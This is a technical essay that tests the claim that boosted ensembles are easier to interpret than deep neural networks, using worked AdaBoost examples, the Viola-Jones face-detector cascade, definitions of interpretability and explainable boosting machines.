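# Are boosted ensembles easier to interpret than deep neural networks? The claim and the Viola-Jones face detector

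## Weighted votes, deep networks and what it means to interpret a model

A boosted ensemble is a model that sorts things into two classes by a weighted vote of many simple classifiers. Some people say that looking at the classifiers with the most heavily weighted votes shows how such a model reaches its decisions, and that nothing similar is possible with a deep neural network. Their standard example is the Viola-Jones face detector of 2001, whose first two features compare the brightness of the eyes with that of the cheeks and the bridge of the nose. Judging the claim requires knowing how boosting weights the votes and deciding what counts as seeing how a model reaches its decisions.

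### How AdaBoost builds a weighted vote

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, explain boosting with a story about a gambler who asks an expert how to pick winning horses. The expert cannot state a complete theory but, when shown the records of a particular set of races, can always give a rule of thumb, such as betting on the horse that has won most often lately. Each rule is crude but a little better than guessing. The gambler must decide which races to show the expert next and how to combine the rules.

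A rule of this sort is a weak classifier, meaning it does somewhat better than chance. Boosting trains weak classifiers one after another, each with more weight on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes in an ensemble. AdaBoost is Freund and Schapire's boosting algorithm, and Viola and Jones used a variant of it.

The weak classifier in the face detector is a decision stump, which compares one feature (a single number computed from the input) with one threshold. Wang (2014), in *An Analysis of the Viola-Jones Face Detection Algorithm*, describes a stump by its feature, its threshold and a direction, which settles whether values above the threshold count as "face" or as "not a face". With stumps as the voters, AdaBoost runs as follows:

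1. Give every training example the same example weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Try every available stump and keep the one with the lowest weighted error e, which is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
3. Give that stump the voting weight a = ½ ln((1 − e)/e).
4. Multiply the weight of each example the stump got wrong by 1/(2e), and the weight of each example it got right by 1/(2(1 − e)).
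5. Return to step 2 with the new example weights, for as many rounds as the designer wants.
6. To classify a new input, count each stump's vote as +1 or −1, multiply it by the stump's voting weight, add everything up and take the sign of the sum.

The claim is about the voting weights, which stay in the finished model, whereas the example weights exist only during training. A stump with an error of 0.5, no better than a coin toss, gets a voting weight of zero. An error of 0.4 gives a weight of 0.20, and an error of 0.1 gives 1.10.

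The example is one round of boosting on five invented image windows, three of which are faces. The only feature is the brightness of the cheeks minus the brightness of the eyes.

| Window | Truth | Cheeks minus eyes | Example weight before | Stump's verdict | Example weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | face | 9 | 0.2 | face | 0.125 |
| B | face | 7 | 0.2 | face | 0.125 |
| C | face | 1 | 0.2 | not a face (wrong) | 0.5 |
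| D | not a face | 4 | 0.2 | not a face | 0.125 |
| E | not a face | 2 | 0.2 | not a face | 0.125 |

The best stump has a threshold of 5.5 and classifies windows above it as faces. It misses only C, perhaps a face in odd lighting, and any other way of dividing the five windows on this feature gets at least two wrong. So e = 0.2 and the voting weight is ½ ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.69. Reweighting multiplies C's weight by 2.5 and the others' by 0.625. C then counts for as much as the other four together, so the stump's error on the new weights is exactly one half. Freund and Schapire note that, for yes-or-no classifiers in general, the update removes the last rule's whole advantage over random guessing, so choosing the same stump again would gain nothing.

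Suppose the second round picks a stump on another feature that gets C right but misses A and E. Its weighted error is 0.25 and its voting weight is 0.55. Suppose the third round picks a stump that misses B and D. Those two windows carry little weight by then, so the error is only about 0.17 and the voting weight is 0.80. Together, the three stumps classify all five windows correctly. For example, the votes for window C add up to −0.69 + 0.55 + 0.80 = +0.66, which is positive, so the window is classified as "face".

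The third stump has the largest voting weight of the three, yet it gets two windows in five wrong, while the first gets only one wrong. This is possible because a voting weight measures a stump's accuracy in its own round, where the examples that earlier stumps got wrong count for more, rather than its accuracy by itself. On real data, a stump's voting weight and its accuracy by itself tend to agree more than they do here. Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, report errors between 0.1 and 0.3 for features selected early and between 0.4 and 0.5 for those selected later. By the formula above, these errors give voting weights of roughly 1.10 to 0.42 for the early stumps and 0.20 or less for the late ones.

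Viola and Jones leave out the factor of one half, as Freund and Schapire did, so their voting weights are twice as large. This doesn't change any stump's share of the vote or any decision. They also count votes as 1 and 0 and answer "face" when the weighted sum reaches half the total voting weight, which is the rule in step 6 in different notation. Their starting weights differ from step 1 because they give half the total to the faces and half to the non-faces, however many there are of each. In the example above, each face would start at 1/6 and each non-face at 1/4. According to Wang, the algorithm would otherwise favour one class from the start.

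Freund and Schapire also proved that the share of training examples the finished ensemble gets wrong is at most exp(−2 × the sum of g² over all the stumps), where g is a stump's edge over guessing, ½ − e. If every stump has an error of 0.4, this bound falls below 2 percent after 200 rounds. The bound covers only the training examples, and accuracy on new images needs a separate argument. But it explains how a boosted ensemble can be very accurate even if none of its stumps is a good classifier, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to understand the ensemble from a few of them.

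### Deep neural networks

A deep neural network is a model of many layers of simple units. Each unit takes the outputs of units in the layer before, multiplies each by a connection strength, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed, simple function. The last layer produces the network's output. Engineers choose the layout first, and training then adjusts all the connection strengths together, in many small steps, to reduce the error of that output. An ensemble, by contrast, adds its rules during training, a difference mentioned in the Georgia Tech lecture *Ensemble Learning Boosting*. Nobody assigns meanings to a network's units, and a single unit may not have one. In an example from the newsletter post *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

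Boosted ensembles and deep networks are more alike than the dispute suggests. In one of their proofs, Freund and Schapire treat the finished ensemble as a two-layer network, with the weak classifiers as the first layer and the weighted vote as the second. If the weak classifiers are decision stumps, each first-layer unit looks at one feature and never changes after its own round of training, and only one sum separates the stumps from the final classification. A deep network has many more layers between its first layer and its output, and training can change all of them at once.

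### What "interpretable" can mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers regularly called models interpretable without defining the term, and that its meaning varied between papers. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined. Lipton insisted that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first define the term, and his division of "transparency" into three senses remains in use.

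The strictest sense of interpretability is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The three-stump ensemble above passes easily. Lipton adds that a large model may need little work for one prediction. A decision tree, for example, may have thousands of branches while any one input follows a single short path. In a plain boosted ensemble, however, every stump votes on every input, so the work grows with the number of stumps. Simulatability therefore depends on size as much as on the type of model. Lipton makes this point against simple models in general, and *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) agrees that one cannot say decision trees are always simulatable or neural networks never are.

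Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Each part of the model (each input, parameter and calculation) must have an intuitive explanation, but nobody has to hold the whole model in mind. In a network, these parts are neurons, layers and blocks, according to the survey *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020). Boosted stumps look most interpretable in this sense, since anyone can follow a rule like "the cheeks are brighter than the eyes by at least this much". Lipton warns, however, that the numbers attached to readable parts can mislead. In a linear model, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Voting weights also depend on context, and the third stump in the example has a weight of 0.80 only because of the two stumps before it.

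Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning lacked this kind of transparency because nobody could guarantee in advance that its methods would work on a new problem. AdaBoost does well here because its procedure is short and has a proven bound, but understanding how a model was trained is different from understanding what it does with a given photograph. The term's meaning has also shifted, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses it for models whose mathematical path from input to output can be inspected. A network with published connection strengths arguably meets that standard too.

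All three senses concern the model as a whole, but people often want to know why it made one decision, such as classifying a particular window as a face. A common answer for networks is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels where a change would most affect the output. Lipton points out that such a map is valid only locally, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different one. For a boosted ensemble, the explanation of one decision is the list of votes on that input. Window B, for example, gets +0.69 from the first stump, +0.55 from the second and −0.80 from the third, a total of +0.44. Each stump's weight is the same for every window, but its vote can change. Someone who looked only at the stump with the largest weight would misunderstand the decision on window B, because that stump voted "not a face" and the other two outvoted it.

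The remaining distinction is between an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness. Most people will at once accept the explanation "It finds faces by looking for dark eyes above bright cheeks." Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this convincing quality plausibility and separate it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. They wrote about language systems, but the distinction applies to any model. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible explanation that does not match what the model computed.

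An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because the highlighted punctuation would lead them to distrust the wrong predictions, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat a model's reputation for being interpretable by design as a claim that somebody has to verify. Attention weights, which indicate how much a language network draws on each word, had the same reputation until several studies cast doubt on it.

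Explanations of a network are hard to verify because researchers cannot observe its reasoning directly and compare the two. They rely on indirect tests instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still lists validating those tests as an open problem. Some tests rely on the assumption that two models use the same reasoning if and only if they make the same predictions. Taken strictly, this implies that a boosted ensemble and a deep network that agreed on every image must have the same explanation. Anyone who thinks that reasoning is visible in ensembles but hidden in networks has to reject that assumption, because the claim is about what happens inside the model.

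Boosted ensembles do have an advantage here, because the complete list of votes is the computation, so an explanation that gives the whole list is automatically faithful. A shortened list, with only the few classifiers that have the largest voting weights, may not be. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation that simplifies the model loses some information. When an explanation can itself be used to make decisions, one measure is fidelity, which is how often those decisions match the full model's. In the invented example, the stump with the largest voting weight matches the full ensemble on three windows out of five. Adding the stump with the next largest weight does not increase fidelity, because the heavier of two votes always wins.

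## How the Viola-Jones face detector decides

The Viola-Jones detector decides whether a small square of a grey-scale image, called a window, contains a face. The smallest window is 24 by 24 pixels. To search a photograph, the detector tests windows at one position after another, then enlarges the window by a quarter and starts again. Viola and Jones ran it on a standard test set of 130 photographs with 507 faces, which meant testing about 75 million windows. On a desktop computer of the time, it could process 15 small images per second.

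The detector is now old technology. OpenCV (2025), in slides about version 5 of its computer-vision library, moves the detector out of the core library and recommends deep-learning detectors instead. The detector is still used for teaching. Huamán's *Cascade Classifier*, a tutorial for the same library, explains the method with the detector's first two features.

### Rectangle features and the integral image

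A rectangle feature is the difference between the summed brightness of adjacent rectangles in the window. The simplest kind subtracts one rectangle from a neighbour of the same size and shape, beside or below it. Another kind compares a middle rectangle with the two on either side, and a third compares the diagonal pairs in a block of four. The rectangles can have any size and position that fits in the window. Viola and Jones put the number of possible features at 160,000. Wang counted exactly 162,336, of which 86,400 have two rectangles, 55,200 have three and 20,736 have four. Since the window has only 576 pixels, many of these features are near-duplicates.

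The features are also crude, responding only to vertical, horizontal and diagonal edges and bars. Viola and Jones accepted this because rectangle features are extremely quick to compute using a table they call the integral image. Each entry is the sum of the pixels above and to the left of a position, including the pixel at that position. The computer fills in the table in one pass over the image and can then find the sum of the pixels in any rectangle from four entries.

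Here is an invented patch of 16 pixels with its integral image:

| Row | Brightness, columns 1 to 4 | Integral image, columns 1 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6, 7, 6, 5 | 6, 13, 19, 24 |
| 2 | 5, 2, 1, 6 | 11, 20, 27, 38 |
| 3 | 6, 8, 9, 7 | 17, 34, 50, 68 |
| 4 | 7, 6, 8, 6 | 24, 47, 71, 95 |

Suppose we want the sum of the nine pixels in rows 2 to 4 and columns 2 to 4. The entry at the rectangle's bottom right corner is 95, which is the sum of the whole patch. We subtract the row above the rectangle (24) and the column to its left (also 24). Both subtractions remove the top left pixel, so we add it back once (6). The result is 95 − 24 − 24 + 6 = 53, the same as adding up the nine pixels. A rectangle of 200 pixels would also need four look-ups.

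The two dark pixels in the middle of row 2 represent the eyes, and the two bright pixels below them represent the cheeks. The cheeks add up to 50 − 27 − 17 + 11 = 17 and the eyes to 27 − 19 − 11 + 6 = 3, so the feature has the value 17 − 3 = 14. Because the two rectangles share an edge, both sums use the entries 27 and 11, and the feature takes six look-ups instead of eight.

The detector also corrects for lighting by dividing each feature's value by the standard deviation of the brightness in the window. A stump that compares the cheeks with the eyes therefore tests whether the cheeks are brighter by at least a set amount, relative to the contrast of the whole window. All 576 pixels affect the contrast, so even a stump that compares two small rectangles depends partly on the rest of the window.

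### How AdaBoost selects the features

Viola and Jones expected that a very small share of the 160,000 features would be enough for a good classifier, and that the main difficulty would be finding them. They therefore limited each weak classifier to one feature. Each round of boosting then selects a feature along with a stump, so AdaBoost also performs feature selection.

Each round searches every combination of feature and threshold. For each feature, the algorithm sorts the training windows by the feature's value and goes through the list once, keeping running totals of the weights of faces and non-faces on each side of the current position. These totals give the weighted error of every possible threshold. With 160,000 features and 20,000 training windows, there are 3.2 billion stumps to compare.

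Selecting features this way takes relatively little computation, because earlier choices affect a new round only through the example weights. Viola and Jones estimate that selecting 200 features takes about 10¹¹ operations. A method that tries each candidate together with all the features already chosen would take about 10¹⁶.

The shortcut affects how to read the finished ensemble, because the choice of each feature, like the size of its voting weight, depends on the features chosen before it. AdaBoost never replaces an earlier choice, and Wang notes that this step-by-step procedure does not guarantee the best possible combination.

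Viola and Jones first built a single ensemble of 200 features. It found 95 percent of faces and wrongly accepted one in 14,084 non-face windows. The photographs in the test set contain more than half a million windows each, so this error rate would produce about 40 false detections per photograph. Viola and Jones wanted a rate closer to one in a million.

### The first two features

The first feature that AdaBoost selected compares the brightness of a wide rectangle across the eyes with that of another across the upper cheeks. According to Viola and Jones, it uses the fact that the eye region is often darker than the nose and cheeks. The second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose, which is usually lighter. Viola and Jones call the initial features "meaningful and easily interpreted", and the detector's reputation for being easy to interpret is based on this phrase.

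Viola and Jones say this only of the initial features. They do not show or describe any feature selected after the second, and elsewhere in the same article they call rectangle features in general "somewhat interpretable". They are careful even about the first feature, writing that it "seems to focus" on the darkness of the eyes. The word "eyes" comes from people who saw the rectangles laid over a typical training face. For each feature, the ensemble contains only the rectangles' positions, a threshold, a direction and a voting weight.

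Still, the interpretation is natural. The first feature covers a large part of the window, and Viola and Jones expect it to tolerate small differences in the size and position of the face. Early features also have much lower errors than late ones, so it is reasonable to think they pick up something common to most faces.

The second feature is harder to interpret than it looks. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, an article about a variant of the same detector, Viola and Jones describe it differently. They say that its selection depends on the first feature, and that it separates faces from horizontal edges by responding to a strong vertical edge near the nose. This fits how boosting works. Any dark band above a bright band satisfies the first feature, whether it is a pair of eyes or the shadow under a shelf. The first feature therefore misclassifies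 the shelf, so boosting gives that example more weight in the second round, where a feature that responds to vertical edges can reject it.

Both descriptions can be true of the second feature. On a face, it measures whether the eyes are darker than the bridge of the nose, and it adds to the first feature by ruling out horizontal edges. But someone who looked at the second feature alone would probably think only of the nose.

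### The cascade

Adding more features to the 200 would have made the ensemble more accurate but slower, and it already took 0.7 seconds to process a small image. Viola and Jones therefore arranged many boosted ensembles in a series called a cascade. Each ensemble is a stage, and if any stage rejects a window, the detector stops processing that window. The detector classifies a window as a face only if it passes every stage.

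The final detector has 38 stages with 6,060 features in total, and Viola and Jones trained it on 4,916 hand-labelled faces. The first stage uses the two features described above. It keeps close to 100 percent of faces and rejects about half of non-faces. The second stage has 10 features and rejects 80 percent of non-faces, again with almost no loss of faces. The next five have 25, 25, 50, 50 and 50 features. The first seven stages contain 212 features in total, while the other 31 average nearly 190 each.

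A cascade can be accurate even when its individual stages are not, because their pass rates multiply. In an example from Viola and Jones, each of ten stages keeps 99 percent of the faces that reach it and lets through 30 percent of the non-faces. Together they keep about 90 percent of faces and let through about six non-faces in a million. A stage can therefore pass many non-faces, but it must reject very few faces, because no later stage can recover a rejected window.

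Ordinary AdaBoost treats missed faces and false alarms alike, and its default threshold for "face" is half the total voting weight. To miss fewer faces, Viola and Jones lower the threshold of each stage until the stage passes nearly all the faces in a separate set of images. They say it is unclear whether AdaBoost's mathematical guarantees still hold after this change.

The cascade greatly reduces computation. The detector computes two features for every window and ten more for the half of non-faces that pass the first stage, an average of seven before the third stage. On the test set, Viola and Jones measured an average of about 8 of the 6,060 features per window. In a smaller experiment, they compared one ensemble of 200 features with a cascade of ten 20-feature stages. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was nearly ten times faster.

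So the first stage is short to make the detector fast. Viola and Jones chose the sizes of the first seven stages partly by hand, and they write that the exact sizes are not critical. They also published two other versions of the detector. *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a smaller one, and the conference paper, *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001), describes one whose first stage has a single feature. Descriptions of the detector may follow any of the three versions. Huamán's tutorial, for instance, gives the stage sizes from the conference paper.

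| Version | Possible features | Stages | Features in total | Features in the first five stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viola and Jones, report of February 2001 | 45,396 | 32 | 4,297 | 2, 5, 20, 20, 20 |
| Viola and Jones, conference paper of 2001 | over 180,000 | 38 | 6,061 | 1, 10, 25, 25, 50 |
| Viola and Jones, journal article of 2004 | 160,000 | 38 | 6,060 | 2, 10, 25, 25, 50 |

(The stage sizes listed in the February report actually add up to 4,667, so at least one of its figures must be wrong.)

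The later stages also learn from different examples. To train a new stage, Viola and Jones ran the unfinished cascade over 9,500 images without faces, which contained about 350 million windows, and collected up to 6,000 windows that it wrongly accepted. They used these as the new stage's non-face examples. Every stage after the first therefore learns to separate faces from windows that all the earlier stages mistook for faces.

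### The first stage as logic

The first stage has only two features, so it is small enough to work out completely. Viola and Jones do not give its voting weights or its lowered threshold, so the analysis below is derived from their voting rule and is not a result they report.

Suppose the two stumps have errors of 0.1 and 0.3, the two ends of the range for early features. In Viola and Jones's notation, with votes of 1 and 0, the voting weights are then about 2.2 and 0.8, and the weighted sum can take only four values:

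| Eyes darker than cheeks | Eyes darker than bridge of nose | Weighted sum | Default threshold of 1.5 | Threshold lowered to 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 3.0 | pass | pass |
| yes | no | 2.2 | pass | pass |
| no | yes | 0.8 | reject | pass |
| no | no | 0 | reject | reject |

At the default threshold, the first feature decides alone and the second never makes a difference, because the heavier of two votes always wins.

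Lowering the threshold from 1.5 has no effect until it reaches 0.8. From 0.8 down to just above zero, a vote from either feature is enough to pass a window. At zero, every window passes. So if the second feature has any effect in the lowered stage, the rule must be "pass if either feature votes for a face". This rule suits a stage that should hardly ever reject a face, because a face with unusually dark cheeks can still pass if the nose feature votes for it.

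Under this rule, the sizes of the voting weights don't matter. If the 2.2 and the 0.8 were swapped, the stage would make the same decision on every window. So in the best-known example of a readable boosted ensemble, it helps to know which two features are in the first stage and how they combine, but not which has the larger weight.

The version with one feature in its first stage is simpler still. Its weighted sum is either zero or the stump's whole voting weight, so lowering the stage's threshold has no effect until it reaches zero, at which point the stage passes every window. Only moving the stump's own threshold can make the stage more lenient without passing every window.

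### Why rejections are easier to explain than acceptances

If the first stage rejects a window, the full explanation is that the place where the eyes should be was not dark enough compared with either the area below it or the strip between the eyes. In a 38-stage version of the detector, the other 37 stages play no part in that decision. The first stage rejects about half of all non-face windows, and most of the rest do not get much further. Viola and Jones report that the average window goes through fewer than two of the 38 stages.

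Rejections late in the cascade take more work to explain. A window is rejected if it fails a single stage, so the explanation only has to cover that stage. But each stage is a weighted vote of features, and the late stages average nearly 190 features.

The detector accepts a window only if it passes all 38 stages, so a complete explanation of an acceptance includes 38 weighted votes and all 6,060 features. The two features in the first stage supply very little of the evidence that the window is a face. Nearly all faces pass that stage, but so do half of non-faces, so passing it only doubles the odds that a window is a face. Viola and Jones estimate that a typical image has about 50,000 windows and at most a few dozen faces. If 25 of the windows are faces, passing the first stage raises the chance that a given window is a face from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

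The average of 8 features per window can therefore be misleading. It fairly describes the detector's typical decision, which is to reject a patch of wall or sky, but users mostly see acceptances, and each acceptance takes 6,060 features. A box that users see may even combine several acceptances. The detector tolerates small shifts, so it usually accepts several overlapping windows around the same face, and Viola and Jones merge these into one box by averaging their corners.

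This difference makes the claim that boosted ensembles are easier to interpret partly right for the detector. There is often a short, faithful explanation of why it ignored a particular piece of background, but there is no such explanation of why it marked a face. "Because the eyes are darker than the cheeks", for example, would also be true of many windows that the detector went on to reject.

### Wang's reimplementation and the part people played

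Viola and Jones show little of what happens in the later stages, but Wang's 2014 reimplementation shows more. Wang trained a new cascade on 1,000 faces, used another 1,000 to check the results, and set each stage to keep 99.5 percent of faces and pass no more than half of non-faces. Training took about 24 hours and produced 31 stages. If each stage met its targets exactly, the cascade would keep about 86 percent of faces and pass about one in two billion non-faces.

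Some stages could not meet their targets, however, and Wang limited the number of weak classifiers in each stage. The limit was 20 for the first stage and rose by 10 per stage up to 200. Once a stage exceeded its limit, it stopped growing and the remaining difficult windows went to the next stage. The stages grew as the task became harder, and the largest had 201 weak classifiers.

Wang shows some of the non-faces used to train stages 21, 26, 27 and 28, and they are harder to tell from real faces in the later stages. Presumably most of them have a dark band where the eyes would be and a brighter area below it, or the early stages would have rejected them. The late stages must then rely on other differences, which may not be as easy to name as "eyes" and "cheeks".

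Some false faces pass the whole cascade, so Wang adds another test. The program confirms a face only if it has accepted enough neighbouring windows of the same size, which for the smallest windows means three. Real faces usually pass this test because the cascade accepts them at several slightly different positions, while many false ones fail it. In Wang's version, the full reason for marking a face therefore includes the cascade's decisions about neighbouring windows.

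Wang also remarks that AdaBoost does not learn what a face looks like on its own, because people label the images and make the first selection of features. In this detector, the designers limited the features to rectangle patterns, which compare the brightness of neighbouring areas. AdaBoost selected the comparison between the eyes and the cheeks from 160,000 such patterns. A single stump is therefore easy to read largely because of the designers' choice. The same algorithm could boost weak classifiers that nobody can put into words, and the result would still be a weighted vote.

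## The case that boosted ensembles show their reasoning

Supporters of the claim can first point out that each weak classifier is a rule that fits into one sentence, with a weight that anyone can inspect, and that the ensemble combines the rules only by adding up their weighted votes. Every decision therefore comes with a list of reasons, like the three votes on window B in the invented example.

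Text classifiers show this better than face detectors do, because their features are words. *BoosTexter* (Schapire and Singer, 2000) boosts rules that each check whether a document contains a particular word or pair of adjacent words. In one illustration, the rule checks for "Bill Clinton". If the term appears, the rule votes strongly for the category "News", weakly for "Finance" and strongly against "Sports". If it doesn't, the rule votes weakly against all three. On a collection of Reuters stories, the first rule that boosting selected votes for company earnings and against every other category when a story contains "vs". Few people would have thought of this rule, but it makes sense once seen. It presumably works because earnings reports compare one period's figures with another's.

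In the version of the system that produced these rules, every voting weight is 1, and the strength of a vote comes from the rule's own output. The most influential rules are therefore those with the largest votes on the document. Another version, which did about as well in most of Schapire and Singer's experiments, lets a rule abstain when its term is missing, so only terms in the document contribute votes. A headline of nine words, the average in one of their collections, contains at most 17 terms (nine words and eight adjacent pairs). Votes from rules about the same term add up to one number per category, so even after 10,000 rounds of boosting, the complete list of reasons for putting the headline in a category has at most 17 items.

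Nobody can write such a list for a deep network. Its last layer also computes a weighted sum, but the terms are outputs of units in the previous layer, which have no names and depend on everything below them. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue that a system is easier to interpret the more its functions sit in identifiable parts. They see the main obstacle as superposition, where a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts overlap in the same neurons. A stump avoids this because it tests a single named feature.

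AI safety researchers have made a similar argument. In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser summarised a common view that testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, but inspecting its workings gives people more ways to check that it is reliable. He quotes Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who wrote that it may be nearly impossible to find out why a complicated neural network made a judgment, while decision trees and Bayesian networks (diagrams of variables linked by probabilities) are much more open to inspection.

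The post never mentions boosting, so it supports the claim about ensembles only by analogy. Muehlhauser also doubted that the advantage holds for large models. A Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network, and comparing 200 rules with 200 nodes may give a different result from comparing 100,000 of each. Boosted ensembles raise the same doubt because they often have thousands of members. The best reply is that many of those members can be merged.

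### From a thousand stumps to ten curves

In *Interpretable Boosted Naïve Bayes Classification*, Ridgeway, Madigan and colleagues (1998) merged the results of boosting naive Bayes, a method that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. If 30 percent of fraudulent insurance claims lack a police report, compared with 10 percent of honest ones, a missing report is three times as common among frauds, and its "weight of evidence" is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. Naive Bayes adds up these weights over all the features. Boosting reweights the training examples and repeats the calculation each round, so the missing report gets a different weight of evidence each time. But if the rounds' scores are added together, the police report's contributions from every round can be combined into a single number.

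Viaene, Derrig and Dedene (2004), in *A case study of applying boosting naive Bayes to claim fraud*, applied boosted naive Bayes to insurance fraud because it combined boosting with the explanatory power of weights of evidence. In *Boosting Methodology for Regression Problems* (Ridgeway, Madigan and Richardson, 1999), three of the method's inventors extended it to predicting quantities and showed that the result is an additive model, whose score is a sum of separate functions, each depending on one feature.

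The same regrouping works for decision stumps. Suppose a model predicts whether a pneumonia patient is at high risk of dying, and three of its stumps test age. The first votes "high risk" for patients over 50 and has a weight of 0.6. The second does the same for patients over 70, with a weight of 0.9. The third votes "low risk" for patients over 85 and "high risk" for everyone else, with a weight of 0.2.

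| Age | First stump | Second stump | Third stump | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 or under | −0.6 | −0.9 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| 51 to 70 | +0.6 | −0.9 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 71 to 85 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| Over 85 | +0.6 | +0.9 | −0.2 | +1.3 |

Plotted against age, the last column is a curve with three steps, and it contains everything the model does with age. More stumps on age would add more steps, but there would still be one curve. If a model has a thousand stumps on ten features, its score is

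F(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g₁₀(x₁₀),

where each g is the sum of all the stumps on one feature. The ten curves have at most a thousand steps between them and give exactly the same score as the thousand stumps on every input. To explain a decision, one reads a single number off each curve, so the list of reasons has ten items.

The curves can also correct a misreading of the individual stumps. Someone who read only the third stump would think that the model treats patients over 85 as low-risk. That stump lowers their score slightly, but overall their age raises it a lot. The best argument for boosted ensembles therefore depends on adding up all the stumps on each feature, however small their voting weights, rather than picking out the stumps with the largest weights, as the popular argument does.

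Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani derived the sum of curves in *Additive Logistic Regression* (2000) and tried it on artificial data with a known classification rule. Each point had ten random features and belonged to one of two classes, depending on whether the sum of the squared features exceeded a threshold. When they boosted stumps on these data and plotted the ten curves, each was roughly a parabola, so a reader could have worked out the rule from the plots, though not from any single stump.

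In a comment published with the article, Ridgeway gave an example where the curve is less helpful. A model of 100 boosted stumps on a single feature misclassified 21.5 percent of new cases, close to the best possible rule's 20.2 percent. But its estimated probabilities zigzagged where the true ones changed smoothly. Ridgeway called this a win for an analyst who only wants predictions and a loss for one who wants to know how the data arose. The zigzags accurately show what the model computes, but not how the true probabilities change.

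### One named feature per voter

The stumps reduce to curves only because each uses a single feature. A decision tree with several branching points can contain a rule like "over 70 and has cancer", which doesn't fit on either the age curve or the cancer curve. According to Friedman and colleagues, a tree with eight end points can combine up to seven features, and boosted trees usually do combine features because each tree uses as many of the important ones as it can. A map can show how two features act together, but plots are much less useful for more than two.

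The word "additive" can make this condition easy to miss. Statisticians call boosting in general "stagewise, additive modeling", meaning that the method adds one classifier after another. Bühlmann and Hothorn warn in a later review that this does not make the model additive in its features. A boosted ensemble of large trees is a sum of trees, but nobody can split it into one curve per feature.

Limiting each tree to a single feature can reduce accuracy. In another of Friedman and colleagues' artificial problems, the right answer depended on six features acting in pairs. Boosted stumps got at least 35 percent of new cases wrong, while boosted trees with four end points reduced this to 13 percent. But Friedman and colleagues expected very complicated combinations to be rare in practice. They also suggested that stumps could be worth fitting just to describe the data, even when another model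 predicts better.

To be easy to interpret, an ensemble must also use few features, and those features must have names. The Viola-Jones detector uses one feature per stump, so each of its stages is technically a sum of curves. But boosting chose those features from 160,000 candidates, so there is little reason to expect many stumps to share one. Merging stumps that share a feature would hardly reduce the number of curves, and few features beyond the first two would have an obvious name. Adding curves from different stages would also be wrong, because any stage can reject a window regardless of the others' results.

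Some early claims that boosting is interpretable did not depend on these conditions. Togaware's data-mining guide describes early work with boosted stumps at the Australian Taxation Office and calls the models "easily and independently interpretable". The word "independently" means that this praise applies to the simple models taken one at a time. Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001) went further and called boosted regression trees "interpretable", but it also presented tools for interpreting them, which people would need less if they could read the models directly.

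### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine is a boosted model that people designed to meet the single-feature condition from the start. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first software for it at Microsoft, based on an earlier method by Lou and others. Ordinary AdaBoost picks whichever feature is best in each round. An explainable boosting machine takes the features in turn:

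1. Start with a flat curve for every feature.
2. Fit a small tree to the model's remaining errors, using only the first feature, and add a small fraction of the result to that feature's curve.
3. Do the same with the second feature, then the third, and so on to the last.
4. Go back to the first feature and repeat the cycle many times.
5. Look for pairs of features that explain some of the errors still left, and add the most useful pairs as extra terms.

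The steps are so small that the order of the features doesn't matter. When two features carry similar information, training on them in turn also partly prevents the model from attributing their shared effect entirely to the first. Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 cycles, with each step scaled down to a hundredth of its size, for the best accuracy and interpretability. A model with 46 features would then add 230,000 small trees. The software would also repeat the training on many random samples of the data and average the results. The reader sees the finished model as 46 curves and a few maps for the pairs of features.

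To make a prediction, the trained model looks up one number for each feature and each pair, adds the numbers and converts the sum into a probability. The software can sort these contributions by size. In one of Nori and colleagues' examples, which predicts income from census data, capital gains contributed most to one person's prediction. This resembles the popular advice to look at the largest weights, but the numbers are specific to that person's prediction and the list also includes the smaller contributions.

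*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), which proposes improvements to explainable boosting machines, calls them "completely interpretable" because adding up the features' contributions explains each prediction exactly. Seet and colleagues agree that each feature's contribution is easy to isolate in a basic additive model, but they point out that most real relationships involve combinations of features. With 46 features, there are 1,035 possible pairs and 15,180 groups of three. An explainable boosting machine stays readable by including only a few of the pairs and none of the larger groups.

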